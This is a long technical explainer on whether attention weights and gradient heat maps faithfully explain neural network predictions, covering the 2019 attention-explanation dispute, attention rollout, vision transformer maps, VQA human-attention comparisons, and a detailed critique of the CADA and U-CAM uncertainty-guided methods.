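The sky still affects the answer by taking weight from the other regions, because the weights must add up to 1. If a tester blocks the sky from the attention layer, the weights become 0.73 for the water and 0.27 for the hull, and the score rises from 1.21 to 3.42. The sky was therefore lowering the score, although a viewer would take the bright patch as evidence for a boat.

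### The dispute of 2019

Researchers who study language models had often presented attention weights as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights produce different predictions, as one might expect if attention weights were explanations.

Most of their models used a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. An attention layer combines these lists, and a final layer gives the answer. The tasks included classifying film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

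The first test used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. On IMDb film reviews, the attention weights had a correlation of about 0.44 with the gradients and 0.34 with the leave-one-out scores. On one question-answering task, both correlations were close to zero. The gradients and the leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more closely than either did with attention.

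For the second test, they changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often barely changed the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the prediction almost the same. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases.

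The encoder, which processes the words before attention combines them, probably explains much of this. After a recurrent network has read the whole review, the numbers for "was" can contain information from "waste". If every word had the same numbers, any set of attention weights would give the same output. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation, because the correlation between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.67 when they used an encoder that processes each word separately.

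In some cases, such as when a model detected diabetes, changing its attention weights often did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the notes were strong evidence of the disease and that nothing else could replace them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Reviews averaged 179 words and the output was a single number, so it was no surprise that many combinations of weights gave the same result.

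Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they gave every word an equal weight and retrained the model. This made almost no difference on two sets of news articles, so they dropped those tasks, arguing that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't depend on it. In the second, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied a great deal for texts about patients without diabetes, which made Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights for those texts less impressive.

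The third test gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows the simpler model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
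| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task. But this test may not measure faithfulness. If the original model put its weight on "was" because the numbers for that word summarised the whole review, the weight would correctly show where the model got its information, but it would be useless to a model that sees only the word "was".

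The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to match the original's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This addresses their own objection, because one set of parameters now has to produce the unusual weights for every text. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words.

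They found such models, but concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy it is to manipulate the weights. Their results are more favourable to Jain and Wallace than that conclusion suggests. On the film reviews, one adversary's attention weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original model's. Its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. A model trained only to match the predictions diverged by just 0.043. So two models can classify reviews equally well and give similar probabilities while having very different attention weights.

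The disagreement was partly about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace meant an account of which inputs were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that if an explanation only has to be plausible, other explanations don't refute it. That defence doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, writing that their adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation. Jain and Wallace accept that gradients are not the ground truth and that a model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

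So neither title's claim holds for every model. A summary of the reply in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) likewise warns against a single verdict for all cases. Attention weights are not arbitrary, but anyone using them as a faithful explanation has to test them for the specific model and task.

Later work tried to correct the weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposals, including one by Kobayashi and colleagues that uses the size of the transformed content as well as its weight. In the boat example, this would help if the sky's value were a list of small numbers, but not if the numbers were large and irrelevant to boats. Serrano and Smith instead multiplied each weight by its gradient. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), ranking words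 by this product was a better guide to which words changed the decision when removed than ranking them by weight alone.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a recent example of attention weights that fail to show what matters to a model's output. It compared cases where a language model followed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where the model's tendency to use the word was strongest, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both. These figures are averages over many parts of the model, so they could hide a difference in a few of them.

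### Following attention through a vision transformer

A vision transformer has many attention layers, which makes the weights harder to interpret. Besides the patch tokens, it usually has a class token, which starts with no image content and gathers information from the patches. The classifier uses only the class token from the last layer. The simplest attention map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in that layer, but by then the token for a hull patch may contain a good deal of information from the water.

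Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input.

1. Take the table of attention weights from every layer. Each layer computes several such tables in parallel, called heads, so average them into one.
2. Halve all the weights and add 0.5 to each token's weight on itself. This represents the residual connection, a shortcut that adds a token's old content to whatever the attention layer brings in.
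3. Multiply the tables together, layer by layer. This multiplies the weights along each path from a final token to an input patch and adds up all the paths between the two.
4. Read off the class token's row, and arrange the patches' numbers in a grid.

In the first layer of a two-layer example, the hull token puts 0.8 of its weight on the water and 0.2 on itself, and the class token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token puts all its weight on the hull, so a map of that layer shows 1 for the hull and 0 for the water. After step 2, the class token's second-layer weight on the hull is 0.5, and the hull's first-layer weights are 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the water. Rollout gives the hull 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the water 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The other 0.5 stays with the class token.

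Rollout corrects for mixing between tokens, but it treats each attention weight as the share of information passed along. It ignores the values, so the error in the sky example recurs at every layer. It also assumes that the residual connection always carries exactly half of the information, and it ignores the layers that process each token between attention steps. It produces the same map for every class.

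Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention maps. In the last of six layers, the rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. In the first layer, before much mixing has happened, the raw weights reached 0.69. For a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and the last-layer correlations were only 0.09 for the raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

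### Adding gradients to the weights

Later methods multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, which makes the map specific to a class and takes the values into account. In the boat example, these gradients are 0.1, 1 and 10. They measure how fast the score rises as each region's weight increases. The products are 0.07, 0.24 and 0.90, which are exactly the regions' contributions to the score. HiResCAM is exact for a similar reason and has similar limits. Once further layers process the result, the products only approximate the contributions, and they can vanish when the score is saturated.

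Gradient attention rollout applies this idea to every layer. It sets the negative products to zero, averages over the heads and combines the layers as rollout does.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) uses a more elaborate method. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, the method starts with a class's score and passes relevance back through the attention layers and residual connections, aiming to keep total relevance constant. It did better than attention-only maps on image and text classification, but it needs access to the model's internals and separate rules for the model's different components.

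The same researchers extended the approach to models that combine images and text in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). In these models, image tokens and word tokens can pass information to each other, so a map has to follow both routes. If the model answers a question mainly from its wording, a map drawn only over the image can't show that. Explanations for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, also depend on the text prompt, as Eshghi and colleagues point out.

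### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Researchers can also apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer. They leave out the class token and arrange the patch tokens in a grid, such as 14 by 14 for 196 patches. Each dimension of the token vectors then serves as a feature map, and Grad-CAM averages the gradients as usual.

Drawing each token's score on its original patch assumes that the token still represents that patch. In a convolutional network, a cell's receptive field surrounds the cell, but a transformer token can take in information from the other side of the image in a single layer. A correct score for a token may therefore highlight the wrong part of the image.

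The choice of layer also matters. When the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens output by the last layer don't affect the score, so their gradients and the Grad-CAM map are all zero. The researcher has to use an earlier point, such as the input to the last attention layer, where the patches can still affect the class token. The gradients there generally differ from patch to patch, so averaging them can cause the same fault as in VGG. If a model instead averages its final patch tokens and passes the result straight to a linear layer, the proof for global average pooling applies, but the map is exact only for the tokens, not for the patches they started from. If a study doesn't report these choices, readers can't tell what its map means.

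### Recent comparisons

One way to judge these methods is to build a transformer whose patch contributions are known. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) does this with the Hindered Transformer, in which patch tokens don't attend to one another and the class token only adds up what it receives from them. The class score is therefore a sum of patch contributions, and these contributions form a built-in heat map.

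On this model, rollout reduces to the average attention weights, so the comparison is close to the boat example, with weights alone against weights multiplied by content. In the insertion test on ImageNet, where higher is better, the built-in map scored 0.57, Grad-CAM 0.49 and rollout 0.40 with zeros as the fill. With a blurred fill, they scored 0.58, 0.53 and 0.45. On pet photographs, also with a blurred fill, Grad-CAM tied with the built-in map on insertion at 0.60 but did worse on deletion.

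The built-in map isn't a complete explanation either. Each attention weight still depends on all the patches, so removing one patch changes the weights of the others, as with the sky. The model's simplicity also reduces its accuracy somewhat, as it classified 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.1% for a standard transformer.

Poolpol and colleagues compared attention and gradient maps on the breast-scan classifier described earlier, which is an ordinary vision transformer. The table gives their results with attention masking. Grad-SAM also multiplies attention by gradients.

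| Map | Separate map for each class | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | No | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | No | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention rollout | No | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-SAM | Yes | 0.412 | 0.525 |
| Gradient attention rollout | Yes | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient attention rollout, averaged over classes | No | 0.409 | 0.537 |
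| Grad-CAM | Yes | 0.336 | 0.637 |

Rollout traces attention back through the layers, but it did no better than the last layer's weights. Using gradients didn't always help either, since Grad-SAM did about as well as plain attention on deletion and slightly worse on insertion. Gradient attention rollout did much better than both methods, but when the researchers averaged its maps over the classes, it scored about the same as last-layer attention on deletion and worse on insertion.

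As with Grad-CAM in the same study, the advantage seems to come largely from having a separate map for each class. But averaging isn't a clean test of this, because the researchers also used the absolute size of the gradients for the averaged maps instead of discarding negative values, which mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it. The scores also come from a single classifier, and in the audit of wafer classifiers, rollout's lead over Grad-CAM depended on the fill.

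### How people's attention was recorded

Another approach compares a model's map with the regions people consider important. Studies often use VQA-HAT, a set of human attention maps that Das and colleagues collected for visual question answering. Online workers made these maps by rubbing the mouse over parts of each blurred photograph to sharpen them gradually.

The researchers tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too soon. For example, a worker asked how many players were in a picture might find two and miss the third. In the second, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen only as much of the picture as someone else would need to answer the question. In the third, they also saw the sharp original photograph.

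To choose between the three versions, the researchers showed the partly sharpened images to other people, who answered 75.2% of questions correctly with images from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% with the original photographs. The second version therefore gave the most useful maps. The full set covers 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions.

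So the maps record what a worker who knew the answer thought another person would need to see, not where people's eyes moved. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that the maps can also be noisy, because workers sometimes sharpen irrelevant regions.

To compare a human map with a model's, Das and colleagues shrink both to 14 by 14 cells, rank the cells of each map by their values and correlate the two rankings. Using ranks means that it makes no difference whether a map is sharply peaked or spread out, as long as the order is the same. Without ties, the rank correlation is

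ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of cells and d is the difference between a cell's two ranks. Suppose a person ranks four cells in the order hull, mast, water, sky, and a model ranks them mast, hull, sky, water. Every cell is one place off, so Σ d² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

Real human maps contain many ties, because people leave large areas untouched. Das and colleagues break the ties by adding tiny random numbers, so part of each ranking is arbitrary. This is one reason even two careful people won't reach a correlation of 1.

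### A good score without seeing the question

The table shows how closely several kinds of map agree with the human ones. All the figures come from Das and colleagues except the one for Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues reported for a model without attention.

| Map compared with human maps | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 |
| Saliency model that never sees the question | 0.497 |
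| Fixed map that is brightest in the centre | 0.458 |
| Attention weights of the most accurate VQA model tested | 0.264 |
| Grad-CAM on a VQA model without attention | 0.136 |
| Random map | 0.000 |

The saliency model, which scores 0.49 in Das and colleagues' summary, predicts where people look when they view a picture freely. It doesn't use the question or the VQA model. As an explanation of a VQA model's answer, its map would be the same for every question about that picture and for every model, so it could be faithful to any of them only by accident. Yet it agrees with people almost twice as well as the best VQA model's attention weights do. Agreement with people is therefore not evidence that a map is faithful, and this applies to U-CAM's scores on the same data too.

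Much of the agreement comes from the middle of the picture, where photographers tend to put the main object and people tend to ask about it. The saliency maps had a 0.877 correlation with the fixed central map. Das and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the human maps that correlated positively with the central one. The correlation with the remaining human maps fell to −0.063 for the saliency model and 0.114 for the best VQA model.

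Das and colleagues found it promising that the VQA model now agreed with the human maps more than the saliency model did. But this result is partly due to the selection, because they kept only the human maps that avoid the centre, where a saliency model puts most of its heat. The VQA model's score also fell by more than half, which suggests much of its earlier agreement came from the same bias towards the centre.

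A low score is just as hard to interpret. Grad-CAM's 0.136 could mean the model used different regions from the ones people used, or that Grad-CAM misrepresented the model. A VQA model can also answer some questions largely from their wording. If it has learned that bananas are usually yellow, it may answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the photograph. A faithful explanation would then give the image little importance, so a map that highlighted the banana would be misleading.

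The score is even weaker evidence when training pushes a model towards the expected regions. In *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018) took boxes around relevant objects and regions from an existing set of annotated images. They trained a VQA model both to answer questions and to match its attention weights to those boxes. The model's attention agreed better with human annotations, as expected from that training.

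Such training does change the model, because the weights determine how much of each region's content reaches the classifier. But because the receptive fields are large, the content inside a box can include information from outside it, and the classifier still receives the question. So a closer match with the boxes doesn't show that the answer depends on the objects in them.

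## How do certainty gradients redirect a model's attention?

U-CAM also trains a VQA model to change where it attends, but uses the model's own uncertainty as guidance instead of boxes that people drew. Its central step comes from CADA, a method that *Attending to Discriminative Certainty for Domain Adaptation* (Kurmi, Kumar and Namboodiri, 2019) introduced for adapting a classifier to a new set of photographs. Both methods need an uncertainty measure that changes smoothly with the network's features, so that it has a gradient.

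### Measuring uncertainty inside a network

To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, the network predicts v, the variance of the random noise in its logits. Training images aren't labeled with correct variances, so the network learns them indirectly. Both methods use Kendall and Gal's procedure, which adds noise with standard deviation σ = √v to the logits and checks how this affects the answer.

1. Draw a random number ε for each logit from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
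2. Add the noise to each logit: ŷ = y + σε.
3. Apply softmax and record the probability of the correct class.
4. Repeat this T times, average the probabilities and take the negative logarithm.

The loss is therefore

L = −log( (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(correct) )

Suppose the logit for "boat" is 2 higher than the logit for "shed", and the noise either raises or lowers that lead by 3.

| Correct answer | Probability without noise | Average probability with noise | Loss without noise | Loss with noise |
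|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.88 | (0.99 + 0.27)/2 = 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Shed | 0.12 | (0.01 + 0.73)/2 = 0.37 | 2.13 | 1.00 |

Noise raises the loss when the network is right and lowers it when the network is wrong. The network can therefore reduce its loss by predicting a small variance for the kinds of image it usually gets right and a large one for the kinds it often gets wrong.

Predictive uncertainty also has to cover the model's parameters. For this, Patro and colleagues use Monte Carlo dropout. They run the network T times with different units switched off, average the softmax probabilities, and compute the entropy of the average:

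H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. For two answers the maximum is about 0.69. They then add the average of the predicted variances:

predictive uncertainty = H + (1/T) Σₜ vₜ

This measure averages the probabilities before computing the entropy, and the order matters. Suppose one run gives "boat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. Each run has an entropy of only 0.06, but the average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. The difference comes from the disagreement between the runs, which is how the measure captures epistemic uncertainty.

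Kurmi and colleagues describe the same calculation in words, but their printed formula takes the entropy of each run and then averages the results. In the example this gives 0.06, which doesn't reflect the disagreement between runs.

A large predicted variance can also outweigh the entropy in the sum, because variance has no upper limit, while entropy has a maximum that depends on the number of possible answers.

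As expected, the model's estimated epistemic uncertainty falls as training data increases. *Uncertainty-CAM* (Patro, Lunayach and Namboodiri, 2020), an extended version of the U-CAM paper, reports values of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ after training on half, three-quarters and all of the data.

### Certainty about where a picture came from

CADA deals with unsupervised domain adaptation, where a classifier has labelled photographs from one source, such as Amazon, but has to work on unlabelled photographs from another, such as a webcam. The objects are the same, but the backgrounds and image quality differ, so accuracy usually drops.

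A common remedy is to train a second network, the discriminator, to predict which set a picture came from. The discriminator and the classifier take the same features as input. On the backward pass, a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the network that produces those features, so the update makes the two sets harder to tell apart. If the features become similar for both sets, a classifier trained on the labelled set is more likely to work on the other.

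Kurmi and colleagues objected that such methods adapt the whole image, although some regions can be adapted better than others. They used the discriminator's uncertainty to choose the regions. Let f be a feature and v the discriminator's uncertainty about the whole image.

1. Compute the gradient of v with respect to f and reverse its sign. This is the certainty gradient, −∂v/∂f.
2. Multiply it by the feature: p = f × (−∂v/∂f).
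3. Keep positive values of p and push negative ones far below zero, by multiplying their size by a constant c: a = ReLU(p) + c × ReLU(−p).
4. Apply softmax to the values of a, and multiply by the certainty of the whole picture: w = (1 − v) × softmax(a).
5. Give the classifier the reweighted feature h = f(1 + w).

The paper calls c a large number, but it has to be a large negative one, because a positive c would give nearly all the weight to the features the step is meant to exclude.

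The product in step 2 is the one HiResCAM uses, with certainty in place of a class score. It estimates how much the feature lowers the discriminator's uncertainty compared with a value of zero. (Later researchers made this kind of calculation a method in its own right, as Wang (2023), in *Gradient Based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, did.)

Here is the calculation for four features, with v equal to 0.2.

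| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature f | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient of the uncertainty | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Product p | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Softmax weight | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Reweighted feature h | 1.25 | 2.81 | 2 | 1.15 |

The second feature gains most. The third raises the discriminator's uncertainty, so it stays the same. The fourth has no effect on the uncertainty but still gets a boost, because softmax turns a zero into a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, so each boost becomes small when there are many features. If the weights were spread evenly over 196 cells, each boost would be at most half a percent.

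The factor 1 − v is odd because the formula doesn't keep v below 1. When v exceeds 1, the factor turns negative, so the features that contribute most to certainty would shrink most.

### Why the foreground?

Kurmi and colleagues reason that certainty about which dataset an image comes from can help a model recognise an object, such as a stapler, because the discriminator is certain in the foreground for most of the training. At first, they suggest, it tells the two datasets apart by their backgrounds. Those are fairly uniform, so their features soon become alike and the discriminator can no longer use them. Objects vary much more between classes and pictures, which makes them harder to adapt, so the remaining differences between the datasets lie in the foreground.

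Noisy regions should get little weight at any stage, because they make the discriminator uncertain. So should regions that the network has already adapted.

Certainty maps from training on Amazon and webcam pictures illustrate this. After 4 epochs (passes through the training data) the maps highlight seemingly random places, after 125 the background, and after 535 the object. By 1,300 epochs the object has been adapted too, and the maps highlight what is left. These maps are only examples, and the paper doesn't measure how much of the certainty falls on objects, which would have been easy to do with outlines of the objects.

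Boosting the regions that make the discriminator certain could also mislead the classifier. Features in those regions still differ between the two sets, and the classifier's labels all come from one set, so it could learn to rely on something that won't carry over to the other. The method needs further training to remove the difference while keeping whatever identifies the object. For example, a copyright tag on every Amazon picture would make the discriminator certain, and the method would boost it just as it boosts an object until the features stopped recording the tag.

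### What CADA gained

The table shows the average percentage accuracy on the unlabelled set. Office-31 has 31 object classes in three sets of pictures. Office-Home has 65 classes in four sets, ranging from clip art to ordinary photographs, and ImageCLEF has 12 classes in three sets. The last two columns are for ResNet-50.

| Method | Office-31, AlexNet | Office-31, ResNet-50 | Office-Home | ImageCLEF |
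|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 68.8 | 76.1 | 46.1 | 80.7 |
| Best earlier method | 77.1 | 87.7 | 62.8 | 87.5 |
| CADA without certainty weights | 78.0 | 87.2 | not reported | not reported |
| CADA, aleatoric certainty | 79.3 | 88.5 | 70.1 | 88.2 |
| CADA, predictive certainty | 80.4 | 89.5 | 70.2 | 88.3 |

The most striking gain is 7.4 percentage points on Office-Home, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the certainty weights, because there is no result without them on that dataset. On Office-31, which has such a result, the weights add a respectable 2.3 or 2.4 points. This doesn't establish that certainty is the reason, since the comparison is with no weights at all. Shuffling the same weights among the features would have shown whether it matters which features they boost.

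Kurmi and colleagues say the predictive version performs best because it includes model uncertainty. That explanation would be doubtful if the code followed the printed formula, which leaves out variation between runs.

CADA applies the weights only during training. When it classifies a new photograph, the classifier receives the unweighted features, and any heat map is an ordinary one, made from a network that was trained differently.

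In their supplementary material, Kurmi and colleagues also compared CAM with maps of the trained classifier's certainty and uncertainty in five examples. When the classifier was right and had little uncertainty, the certainty map looked like CAM. In two cases the classifier was right but very uncertain, and CAM looked like the uncertainty map instead. They concluded that CAM was unreliable in those two cases and that the certainty map gave a better explanation.

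The opposite conclusion seems more natural. They write that the classifier made its one wrong prediction from uncertain regions. If so, CAM was right to highlight those regions, and a map that leaves them out hides the cause of the mistake. In that example, the certainty map resembled the map for the true label instead.

### The U-CAM training step

Patro and colleagues applied the idea to VQA. Their setup has no second dataset, so they replaced the discriminator's uncertainty with the model's uncertainty about its answer. They also replaced the feature in CADA's product with another gradient, and this change matters a good deal.

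Their algorithm repeats the following steps during training.

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into features, and a recurrent network turns the question into a list of numbers. An attention network combines them into attended features f.
2. A classifier computes a logit for each possible answer from f. A second branch predicts the variance.
3. Compute the classification loss L_y, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer.
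4. Compute the uncertainty loss L_u from noisy copies of the logits.
5. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to f. Call these g_y and g_u.
6. Multiply them and reverse the sign: m = −λ × g_u × g_y, where λ is a positive constant.
7. Keep the positive values of m, and multiply the size of the negative ones by γ, a large negative number.
8. Apply softmax to turn the results into weights.
9. Add the weights to g_y.
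10. Use this altered gradient to update the attention network.

The version called A-GCA uses aleatoric uncertainty to set the size of the noise, and P-GCA uses predictive uncertainty.

Uncertainty about f concerns the picture and the question together. Patro and colleagues pair the question "Which kind of animal is it?", which nobody can answer without the picture, with a picture in which one of the animals could be mistaken for a dog. In their example, reducing the uncertainty of the combined features gave a better-looking map than reducing it for either input alone. Because the uncertainty concerns both inputs, the model can also become more certain by relying on the wording of the question.

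The notation does not make it entirely clear where f sits in the network. The paper describes the attention network's output as a vector, and an ordinary attention layer sums the content of all the regions, leaving no separate number for each one. But the equation for normalising the weights runs over the rows and columns of a grid, so the gradients are presumably taken with respect to features that the attention network has weighted but not yet summed.

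The uncertainty loss has three parts:

- The noisy classification loss, L_p. This is the loss for the correct answer after the noise has shifted the logits.
- The variance equaliser. It penalises large variances, to keep training stable.
- The uncertainty distorted loss. It is meant to stop L_p from straying far from L_y.

The paper gives two formulas for the last of these, and they don't match. The equation in the text uses L_p − L_y if that is positive, and α(exp(L_p − L_y) − 1) otherwise. The algorithm uses exp(L_y − L_p)², which could mean the square of the exponential or the exponential of the square. Suppose L_y is 1 and the noise gets more damaging, so that L_p rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The penalty from the equation in the text rises from 0.5 to 1.5. If the algorithm squares the exponential, its penalty falls from 0.37 to 0.05, which would reward the damage. If it takes the exponential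 of the square, its penalty rises from 1.28 to 9.49.

Other errors are easier to correct. One equation multiplies the noise by the variance instead of its square root, so a predicted variance of 4 would produce noise with a variance of 16. Another lacks the minus sign in front of the logarithm, so minimising it would make the correct answer less likely. The algorithm has the correct version of both.

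U-CAM therefore retrains the model rather than just redrawing its heat map. The altered gradient changes the attention network's parameters, and afterwards the model answers questions without computing certainty weights.

U-CAM also intervenes less directly than CADA. CADA changes the features that the classifier receives during training, while U-CAM leaves those features alone and changes the correction that the attention network gets afterwards. Uncertainty enters U-CAM's training twice, because L_u is both part of the overall cost and a source of the weights.

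### What the product selects

Patro and colleagues say that a positive product marks regions where "attention certainty is activated". They want to keep the regions that, if strengthened, would make the answer more probable, and they expect negative values to belong to other categories in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues gave the same reason for using the ReLU in Grad-CAM.

But Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a class score, and U-CAM uses the gradient of a loss. A good feature raises the score and lowers the loss, so its two gradients normally have opposite signs. (They are exactly opposite if one uses the logarithm of the correct answer's probability as the score, because the loss is that number with a minus sign.)

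The table lists the four sign combinations with λ set to 1. The last column shows the product if the gradient of such a score replaces g_y.

| g_y | g_u | Effect of raising the feature | Product as printed | Product with a class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.2 | Lowers both losses | −0.1, suppressed | 0.1, kept |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | Lowers classification loss, raises uncertainty loss | 0.1, kept | −0.1, suppressed |
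| 0.5 | −0.2 | Raises classification loss, lowers uncertainty loss | 0.1, kept | −0.1, suppressed |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Raises both losses | −0.1, suppressed | 0.1, kept |

The method should favour the feature in the top row, because strengthening it makes the correct answer more probable and reduces the uncertainty loss. But the product as printed is −(−0.2)(−0.5) = −0.1, so the algorithm suppresses that feature. It keeps the features in the two middle rows, which reduce one loss and increase the other when strengthened.

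Using a class score fixes the top row but not the bottom row. This was probably the intended method, since the paper describes the gradient of the loss as the Grad-CAM explanation. In the bottom row, a feature that makes the correct answer less probable and also raises the uncertainty loss has two unfavourable gradients, and their product is the same as for two favourable ones. To separate the two cases, the algorithm would have to check the sign of each gradient before multiplying.

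CADA largely avoids this problem because it multiplies the certainty gradient by the feature. Features are never negative after a ReLU, so the sign of the product depends only on the certainty gradient.

The top and bottom rows are likely to be the most common in practice. The main part of L_u is L_p, the loss for the same correct answer with some noise added, so a change that lowers L_y will usually lower L_u too. In the extreme case, the predicted noise is negligible and small changes to the features don't alter that. L_p then equals L_y, the other two parts of L_u contribute no gradient, and g_u equals g_y. The product becomes −λ × g_y², which can't be positive for any feature.

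The softmax weights still add up to 1, and the least negative value gets the largest weight. If two features have loss gradients of −0.5 and −0.01 and γ is −1,000, their products are −0.25 and −0.0001, which step 7 turns into −250 and −0.1. The second feature then gets almost all the weight, although it matters less to the answer.

### Two ways to normalise, with opposite results

The equation for the next step also differs from the algorithm. The algorithm applies softmax to the values from step 7, while equation 8 divides each value by their sum. With large negative values, this difference reverses the selection. The table continues with the same four features, again with γ at −1,000.

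| Effect of raising the feature | Value after step 7 | Softmax weight | Value divided by sum | g_y before | g_y with softmax | g_y with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers both losses | −100 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lowers only classification loss | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.0005 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Lowers only uncertainty loss | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.0005 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raises both losses | −100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

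The sum is −199.8, so dividing by it makes negative values positive. The features that step 7 suppressed therefore get all the positive weight.

Neither version strengthens the features it selects. Training moves each feature opposite to its gradient, so it raises a feature whose gradient is −0.5. Adding a positive weight to the gradient therefore always pushes the feature down. With softmax, training stops raising the second feature and lowers the third twice as fast. With division, it stops raising the first, even though raising it would have reduced both losses. To strengthen the selected features, the algorithm would have to subtract the weights, even with a class score in the product.

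With only four features, the weights are as large as the gradients. If half the cells in a grid of 196 had positive products, each of those would get a weight of about 0.01. How much a weight of that size matters depends on the size of the loss gradients, but the direction is still wrong.

So the printed equations do not do what the paper says the method does. The trained models may not have the same fault, because researchers' code often departs from the formulas in their papers. DelTA Lab, the group's laboratory, lists public code for both U-CAM and CADA. One would have to find the line that multiplies the two gradients, check whether g_y there comes from a loss or a score, and see whether the code adds or subtracts the weights. Patro and colleagues repeat the equations and the algorithm in the extended version without correcting them. The criticism may not apply to the later journal version,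 Patro, Lunayach and Namboodiri (2021), *Uncertainty Class Activation Map (U-CAM) using Gradient Certainty method*.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the code did something useful. In the extended version, adding the uncertainty loss to a VQA model with stacked attention raised its accuracy from 58.7% to 59.5%, and the full method raised it to 60.4%. But the comparison doesn't include variation between training runs, and changing the gradients can help a network for reasons other than the intended one, as adding random noise to them sometimes does.

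### The map at test time needs an answer too

Patro and colleagues write that they also use the gradients of the two losses to map the regions responsible for an answer. A loss compares the model's output with a label, which during training is the correct answer from the dataset. Neither the paper nor the captions on the project page specify what replaces that label when someone draws a map after training.

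One option is to compute the loss against the model's own answer. The map then explains what the model did, and anyone can draw it for a new photograph. But this loss has a weak gradient when the model is confident. Its gradient with respect to the chosen answer's logit is −(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability, so it is −0.5 when p is 0.5 and only −0.01 when p is 0.99. Rescaling the map's colours would hide this difference from the viewer.

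The other option is the correct answer from the dataset. Suppose the photograph shows a napkin and the model answers "paper". A map for "napkin" shows what evidence the model had for an answer it didn't give. That can be useful to a researcher, but it doesn't explain the mistake, and it can be drawn for a new photograph only if someone knows the correct answer.

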